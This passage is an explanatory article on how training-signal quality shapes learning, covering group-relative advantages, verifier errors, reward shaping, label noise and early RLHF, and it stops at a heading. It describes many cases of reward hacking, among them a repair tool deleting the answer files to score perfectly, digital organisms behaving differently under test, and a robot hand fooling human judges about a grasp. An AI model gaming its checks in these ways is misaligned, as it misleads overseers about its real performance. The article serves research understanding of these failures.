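# How the quality of training signals shapes what AI systems learn, and when they find unintended strategies

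## Training signals and how they differ from what designers want

A training signal is any feedback that changes a machine-learning system while it trains. Examples include the label on a photograph, the score in a computer game, a person's choice between two answers and the result of a software test. Each stands in for something the designer wants but cannot write down exactly or measure cheaply enough to train on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons: human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and nobody has a simple algorithm for truthfulness or safety. Training makes the system better at whatever the signal measures. Whether the system also gets better at what the designer wanted depends on the quality of the signal and how hard training pushes the score up.

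### From labels to rewards

An image classifier gives each possible answer a probability. Suppose that for one photograph it gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, and the label is "cat". The usual training rule computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the label (here about 0.92), and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers slightly to reduce it. This makes "cat" more probable for this photograph and for others like it. If the annotator had typed "dog" by mistake, the same rule would have made "dog" more probable instead.

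Reinforcement learning, the method behind many game-playing programs and much of the training of current language models, works from rewards instead. A reward is a number that scores something the system has already tried. It carries less information than a label because it doesn't show a better attempt. Researchers call the system in training the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or, in a language model, to answers. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. Training raises the probability of rollouts that earned a high reward and lowers the probability of those that earned a low one. If an answer never appears among the rollouts, whether it is an elegant proof or a crude trick, it earns no reward, and training can favour it only indirectly, through similar answers that do appear.

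The intended reward is the score that would match what the designer wants; many papers call it the true reward or the oracle reward. It is usually not available during training, so training uses another score, the proxy reward, in its place. For language models, the proxy often comes from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second model that developers train on human or AI judgements to predict which outputs the judges prefer. A verifier is a program or model that automatically marks an answer right or wrong, for instance by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running code against tests. A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

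Whether a reward is a mistake depends on what the designer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps. Rewarding this answer is right if the designer wants correct final answers, but it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. An error rate therefore means little unless the designer's goal is stated.

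### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing what the policy usually earns on the same question. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a simple way to make the comparison in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and most openly published reasoning models now rely on it or a close variant. The policy answers one question several times, a reward model or verifier scores every answer, and each answer then receives an advantage:

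advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, roughly in proportion to its size.

Take a group of 8 answers of which the verifier accepts 2. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, the mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each accepted answer gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. Each of the other six gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. (This standard deviation divides by the group size, as in the formula that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. Software that divides by one less than the group size would give +1.62 and −0.54.) The same arithmetic for other groups of 8:

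| Accepted answers | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, where the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) When only one answer differs from the rest, that answer gets a large positive or negative advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

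The formula doesn't account for whether the verifier was right. Suppose that one of the two accepted answers in the example is correct and the other is a false positive. Both get +1.73, so training reinforces them equally. If one of the six rejected answers was correct but in an odd format, it gets −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training against a verifier), explains that as accepted errors become more common, the average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls. As the table shows, when a question is so hard that no answer is right, a single false positive gets +2.65, the highest value possible in a group of eight.

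Common training methods clip each update, so a single update changes the policy only a little. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe published by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that at the usual setting, a fragment of text with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2% in one update. These increases compound, so if the probability rose by the maximum each time, it would pass 50% after 22 updates. A rare behaviour can therefore be hard to notice for a while and then spread quickly.

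### Accuracy, amount and design

The quality of a training signal can be divided into three properties, though people often treat it as one. Accuracy is how closely the proxy reward agrees with the intended reward. Amount is how much usable feedback the system gets, in labels, comparisons or scored rollouts. Design covers when the feedback arrives and what it scores.

A raw count of training questions can overstate how much signal they provide. During the *DAPO* runs, the policy answered a growing share of questions correctly on every attempt, and it could learn nothing from those groups of answers. *DAPO* therefore sampled extra questions and discarded every group whose answers were all correct or all wrong. Adding this step raised the model's score from 42 to 50 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. It was the last of several changes added one after another, so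 the 8-point gain is specific to that order. The verifier was no more accurate than before, but the policy had more groups it could learn from.

*DeepSeekMath* describes two ways to score a long solution. One gives a single score at the end and assigns every word the same advantage, so a good third step in a failed proof is penalized as much as the mistake in step seven. The other uses a model to score each step, and each word's advantage depends on the scores of its own step and all later ones. Scoring each step provides more frequent feedback and more information about where a solution went wrong, but it requires a way to grade individual steps, which is harder to build than a way to check a final number.

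A design choice can also make the training signal less accurate. Developers commonly cap the length of an answer and penalize any answer that runs over. Some of those answers are soundly reasoned but too long, so the penalty is a false negative. When *DAPO* left cut-off answers out of the update, the score on the same problems rose from 30 to 36.

### Errors that a policy can and cannot exploit

Two training signals with the same error rate can have quite different effects. Suppose a school's scanner misreads one answer sheet in twenty at random, regardless of who filled it in or what they wrote. Pupils cannot make a lucky misreading more likely, so they still need to know more to raise their average mark. The errors weaken the incentive to learn a little, since a right answer now earns its mark 95% of the time and a wrong one earns it 5% of the time, but right answers still earn far more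 marks on average.

If a teacher gives full marks to any essay longer than five pages without reading it, pupils can exploit the error. Once a few of them notice, or happen to write a long essay and are rewarded for it, essays get longer but not necessarily better.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors can depend on whether the output is correct, but not on the question or anything else about the output. Systematic errors depend on features of the question or the output, such as a keyword or closeness to the right number. The rates of false positives and false negatives stay constant throughout training if errors are random, but can change if they are systematic, because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid the errors. The teacher's error rate may be close to zero in September, if nobody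 has yet written five pages, but that would not predict the rate in June.

Some systematic errors are not exploitable. If the answer key has a misprint for question 7, the class loses the marks on that question, but students can't learn a way of writing that triggers the same error elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive "exploitable" only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy, so the same flaw in a verifier can be harmless with one model and matter a great deal with another that happens to trigger it more often.

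### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and distance from the start

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring highly on the proxy reward with a strategy that fails the intended task. The best-known case is probably a boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Reward hacking doesn't require any intent on the system's part.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but whose reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy reward and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these results at 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if one policy can be better than another by the proxy but worse by the true reward. Leaving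 something out of the proxy does not always make the pair hackable. If the robot's reward counts the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no cleaning plan scores higher than another on the proxy but lower by the owner's values.

They also prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, the only unhackable proxy rewards are constant ones, which teach nothing, and ones that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. But a proxy counts as hackable if any switch between policies would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, and training may never come near such a switch, so the result doesn't show that hacking will happen in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs when optimising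 the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Under this definition, a system could cheat on a fair share of its tasks and not count as hacking, as long as it earned more true reward overall than the base policy.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest way this happens with a basketball team that picks players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with skill, so the tallest candidates will not be the best ones. A worse failure occurs when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a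 weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, how often very large discrepancies occur.

The standard measure of how far training has moved a policy from its starting point is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and starting policies give to the same answers. It is the average, over answers drawn from the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. An unchanged policy scores 0. If training takes one style of answer from 10% to 90% of the output, and the answers within each style keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is about 1.76. Experimenters plot the proxy reward and the intended reward against this divergence to find the point of overoptimisation,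 where the proxy reward still rises while the intended reward falls.

Many training methods also penalise KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. Some subtract a multiple of it from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* instead puts the penalty, with a weight of 0.04, directly into the training objective. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. In any case, the penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is an improvement. Raising the probability of a set of answers from 10% to 90% gives the same KL divergence of 1.76 nats whether those answers are better mathematics or contain a phrase that fools the verifier.

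### Surprises that designers welcome and exploits that they reject

Designers use search and training partly in the hope of finding solutions they would not have thought of, so an unexpected solution is not necessarily a failure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and virtual creatures in computers. Some involve scoring functions that measured the wrong thing, and some involve bugs that evolution exposed. Others, grouped under a separate heading, involve solutions that went beyond what the experimenters had thought the process could produce. The researchers were surprised in every case, and Lehman and colleagues define surprise in terms of the experimenter's expectations.

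Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare two cases. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which astonished experts and proved pivotal. In a simulated stacking task, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart.

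A practical test follows from the discussion of the block: the designer can write a fuller specification and check whether the solution still earns the reward. If the red block's top face had to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face had to line up with the blue block, the flip would earn nothing. Move 37 needs no such check, because winning at Go by the rules was the whole aim. The test settles only the clearer cases, and the verdict still depends on the purpose, since the flipped block is a success for someone who is only testing whether an algorithm can maximise a given score.

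The same system can find both intended solutions and loopholes. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The search does not retrain the language model, but selection by score shapes the programs much as reward shapes a policy. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. It also found loopholes in the verifiers, often enough that the mathematicians described a "cheating phenomenon". Both the new constructions and the loopholes reached them as programs with high scores.

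## Hand-written rewards and labels, 1990s to 2020

Before developers trained reward models on human judgements, they usually wrote rewards by hand, as formulas or a few lines of code. A reward for success alone is fairly easy to get right but hard to learn from, because an untrained system may never succeed, and then every attempt gets the same reward of zero. Smaller rewards for progress help the system learn sooner, but it may find a way to keep collecting them without finishing the task. Researchers call these shaping rewards, after the way animal trainers build up a trick in stages.

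### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An agent that keeps falling over will almost never get that far by luck, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards on the part of each lap that faced the goal and losing nothing on the rest. Riding in circles of a certain size is also very stable, so learning to balance encouraged the same behaviour.

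A simpler case shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose an agent stands ten steps from its goal and earns +1 for each step nearer and 0 for each step away. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ (gamma) of 0.99 per step, so a reward one step later counts 0.99 as much, a reward two steps later counts 0.99² as much, and so on. Walking straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.6

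Stepping forward and back forever earns a point on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The highest-scoring plan is to walk to within one step of the goal and then go back and forth, which earns about 54.1 points. A bonus for arriving would have to exceed about 49 points for finishing to earn more. With a discount factor of 0.999, which gives later rewards more weight, the bonus would have to be about ten times larger.

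### Potential-based shaping

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a hint must take to avoid this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a map. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

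Moving uphill earns a reward, and moving back down costs roughly the same amount. To see why no route can exploit this, add up the shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later state along the way. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

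γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the first term is zero when the agent finishes. If the agent never finishes, the term approaches zero as γᵀ does, provided the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

In the ten-step example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that it starts at −10 and ends at 0. The first step forward now earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90. The totals from shaping alone are:

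| Behaviour | +1 nearer, 0 away | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.6 | 10 |
| Back and forth forever | 50.3 | 10 |
| To within one step, then back and forth | 54.1 | 10 |

Since the hints add the same amount to every plan, the agent's choice between plans depends only on the original reward, and even a single point for arriving makes the agent prefer to finish. The potential is zero at every ending because if some endings had a higher potential than others, the leftover term would make the agent favour them, whether or not the designer wanted them.

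*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, bases its proof on the value of each action, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction applies to action values under any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

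Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore needs to know more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the theorem by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

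The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used estimates. In a grid where each move went the intended way 80% of the time and otherwise in a random direction, they estimated the number of moves remaining as roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and set the potential to minus that number.

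Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimated action values and correct it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as leaving the rewards unchanged and adding each state's potential, Φ(s), to the starting estimates. The potentials therefore act as a first guess at the action values, and a bad guess can greatly slow the search for the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of shaping also depends on the algorithm's starting estimates and the size of the ordinary rewards, and that shifting all the potentials by a suitable constant can increase this benefit.

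*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) tested potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot, a far larger problem than a grid world, and found only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how heavily designers weighted them, which saves work because designers usually have to find those weights by trial and error.

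The guarantee is also relative to the original reward, so if that reward encourages the wrong behavior, potential-based shaping will preserve the mistake.

### Learning from wins and losses alone

Some tasks need no hints, because success is easy to define and happens often enough to learn from. The clearest example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started from random play and trained only on games against itself, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program in the series.

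The rules of Go decide who has won, so the proxy reward and the intended reward were the same, and the program could not raise its score by fooling the scorer. Self-play also gave the program useful feedback while it was still a beginner, because every game has a winner and a loser however badly both sides play. The opponent improved at the same pace as the learner, so the results never settled into all wins or all losses. The program also got more than one bit of feedback per game. It searched through possible continuations before each move, and training taught the network to predict the moves that came out best in the search as well as the final result.

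Even when the training signal is exact, a policy learns only about the situations it encounters in training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program that learned largely from self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was a weak player by ordinary standards. KataGo's reward had correctly reflected who won each game, but self-play had rarely produced the positions that the attacker steered towards.

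A score can also be correct while the simulator is faulty. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation phase, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first.

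The researchers expected the contest to end there. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let an agent move itself and a box it was gripping, even when it was standing on the box. The hiders responded by locking every box in place during the preparation phase. In other runs, agents exploited the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena.

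### Scores that missed the point

The richest early record of unintended strategies comes from digital evolution, where researchers keep a population of programs or designs, score each with a fitness function, and breed from the highest scorers. In one of the oldest examples collected by Lehman and colleagues, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks in 1994 and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or snake-like motion, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, some somersaulting to travel further. He fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

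Changing a score to close one loophole sometimes opened another. Krcah, who bred simulated creatures to jump, first measured the highest point that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures won by being tall and standing still. He then measured how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Scores rose almost tenfold, but the new winners were long thin poles with heavy heads. They toppled head first, swinging the measured block at the foot of the pole high into the air without jumping.

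Programs that repair other programs also found gaps in software tests. Researchers gave GenProg, an evolutionary repair tool, a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, candidates were scored by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave every candidate a perfect score. This was more serious than the empty list, which affected only the score of the program that returned it.

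Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured every mutant in an isolated test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady at first, then rose. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test environment's unchanging inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal ones, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism about to reproduce faster than its ancestors.

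Lehman and colleagues suggest that such strategies turn up so readily because exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Falling over requires only a tall body, while walking requires limbs and a controller that coordinates them. A harmless example in the collection supports the general idea. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting them to steer smoothly, but many spun their way there instead. A very large share of the possible controllers produce spinning, whereas smooth steering needs a delicate balance between the wheels. The easiest strategy to find was also a good one in this case, because spinning coped better with differences between individual robots.

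OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from reinforcement learning, in which an agent was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and gives no direct reward for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

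Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) treat those points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, and the theorem explains the failure. The agent earned points for hitting a target but lost none when the target reappeared. Under a potential-based scheme, it would have lost roughly as many points each time a target came back. The points had worked well enough for human players, who already knew that the aim was to finish the race.

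The clearest measurements of the trade-off between rare rewards and hints come from a simulated robot arm. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained it to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 time steps. With a reward for success alone, the arm could learn to grasp a brick, or to stack one already in its gripper. It learned nothing on the full task, because random movement almost never produces a grasp followed by a stack. They then tried several sets of hints:

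| Rewards | Result on the full task |
|---|---|
| 1 for a finished stack | No learning |
| The same, plus 0.25 for lifting the brick | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| The same, plus 0.125 for reaching the brick | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| All of these, plus rewards that rise smoothly as the gripper nears the brick and the brick nears its place | Learned to stack |

Each added hint created another opportunity for mistakes. Besides the arm that flipped the brick over, Popov and colleagues report arms that learned a grip unsuitable for stacking, and arms that held the brick without ever putting it down. The arms kept holding the brick because they received a reward of 0.25 on every step that they held it in the air, and this reward stopped shortly before the reward for stacking began. An arm that had not yet discovered stacking therefore experienced only the loss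 of reward. If a lifted brick had instead been given a potential of 0.25, holding it still would have produced zero or slightly negative reward.

Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without hints. They started each practice attempt at a random point along the path of an arm that could already do the task, so some attempts began just before success. The arm then learned the task from only the reward for a finished stack. It needed less than 1 million time steps, compared with just under 10 million when learning from scratch with hints. This method requires a demonstrator, but the reward still matches the intended result exactly. Their trained policies completed the full task from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

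### What a list of cases can establish

By 2016, researchers had seen enough of these cases to treat them as one problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed reward hacking among five practical research problems. They traced it to several causes, including goals that an agent can only partly observe, measures that stop tracking the goal when strongly optimized, and agents that can tamper with how their reward is computed. They argued that its appearance in so many fields suggested a general problem, and they expected it to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

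By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of AI systems finding unintended strategies, including a simulated robot hand that fooled its human judges. They concluded that designers have difficulty capturing the intended task in a reward, avoiding false assumptions about the environment, and preventing the agent from tampering with the reward. They also warned that better algorithms would make specifying the task correctly more important, since a stronger learner is better at finding whatever scores highly.

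Such collections show that unintended strategies occur across very different methods and tasks, but not how common they were or whether they were becoming more common. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a set of "greatest hits", which favours striking failures, and nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what its designers wanted. Yet Lehman and colleagues also point out that researchers usually fix such bugs without publishing them, so the published cases may be a small fraction of the total.

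In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple checks for flaws in a reward function and applied them to published work on reinforcement learning for driving. They found flaws in almost all of the reward functions they checked. Because they examined a defined set, their result comes closer to a rate than a list of anecdotes does, and it is stronger evidence that careful researchers often write poor rewards. However, a flawed reward does not always lead to a policy that exploits it.

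In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) writes that the early systems found high-scoring behaviour "more or less by accident", and that training then reinforced it.

### Wrong labels and misleading ones

Image classifiers in the same years learned surprisingly well from labels with random mistakes. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The network still recognised more than 90% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set.

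For each correct label there are 100 random ones, and because there are ten digits, about 10 of those are also right by chance. The correct digit therefore receives about 11 of the 101 labels, and each wrong digit about 10. This lead is only about one percentage point, but it always favours the correct digit, and with enough examples the network can learn from it. Rolnick and colleagues found similar tolerance when the errors favoured easily confused classes rather than being spread evenly. If a wrong label had become more common than the right one, however, the network would have learned the wrong answer.

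Rolnick and colleagues found that networks needed larger training sets to tolerate noisier labels, because many examples contributed nothing but noise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, showed that standard image networks could memorise a training set whose labels were entirely random, reaching almost no training error while learning nothing useful. Noise in the test labels distorts comparisons between models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the test labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong.

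Models can also learn unintended strategies from labels that are mostly correct. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from different hospital systems. About 34% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore predict the label fairly well by recognising where a scan came from. Networks trained to identify the source did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the scans, using clues that included the metal markers technicians place beside the patient.

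Zech and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on scans from two sources scored 0.931 on new scans from those sources but 0.815 on scans from Indiana University. A rule based only on which of the two sources a scan came from would have scored about 0.86 on the combined set.

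To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets that differed only in those rates. When both sources had the same rate, the network did about as well on the Indiana scans as on scans from the sources it was trained on. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on scans from its training sources, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Rogero counts this as reward hacking and cites it as evidence that reward hacking can occur without reinforcement learning. The hospital clue made the network's task easier, whereas random label errors would have made it harder, so the usual test score rose as the fault got worse.

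*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays relied partly on features unrelated to the disease. Their performance fell when the researchers tested them on scans from other hospitals.

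## Rewards learned from human judgements, from 2017

People can often recognise a good result that they could not easily describe in a formula. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip in two ways. First they wrote a reward by hand, which took two hours, and the robot learned to flip. In the other method, which used no hand-written reward, a person watched pairs of short video clips of the robot and chose the better attempt about 900 times, in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the flip learned from these choices as more elegant.

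This approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard stage in training chatbots. A reward model learns from people's choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Designers no longer have to write the reward themselves, but mistakes in people's judgements, as well as in the reward model, can now shape what the policy learns.

### From comparisons to scores

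Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose between two clips because people found it much easier to make consistent comparisons than to give consistent marks. To learn from these choices, the reward model gives each output a score, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer output A to output B:

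P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. As with the image classifier, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and training pushes the scores closer together, about 2.7 times as strongly.

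Over many judgements, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches how often people choose each answer. The best-fitting gap is zero if people split evenly, about 1.0 if 73 of 100 prefer A, and about 4.6 if 99 do. Disagreement therefore shrinks the gap, as if the two answers were about equally good, but people may also disagree because half of them read carelessly or because they want different things.

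Under the plain formula, a single careless answer on an easy comparison can produce a huge penalty. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person chooses at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so no single judgement can produce a penalty above about 3.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons can only reveal differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. This doesn't affect methods that compare each answer's score with its group's average, because the extra 5 cancels out.

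### Robots, Atari games and a misleading camera angle

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people usually took three to five seconds to choose between them. However, each result with real human feedback came from a single training run.

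The researchers also generated artificial comparisons by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it also rewarded behaviour that usually came just before a high reward. Human judges helped in a similar way in the racing game Enduro. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by luck, but the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed the same kind of agent trained on the game's score.

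Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each game. Agents learned substantially on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. On Qbert, however, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to finish the first level. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of Qbert may have been too confusing to judge. Across the games, human comparisons often worked about as well as a set of artificial comparisons 40% smaller.

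The timing of the judgements also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only about the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Collecting new comparisons as the agent improved helped prevent this, because the reward model could learn from people's judgements of the new behaviour.

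New comparisons could not help when the judges were mistaken. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had correctly learned what the judges approved of. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

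### How many judgements, and how much judges agree

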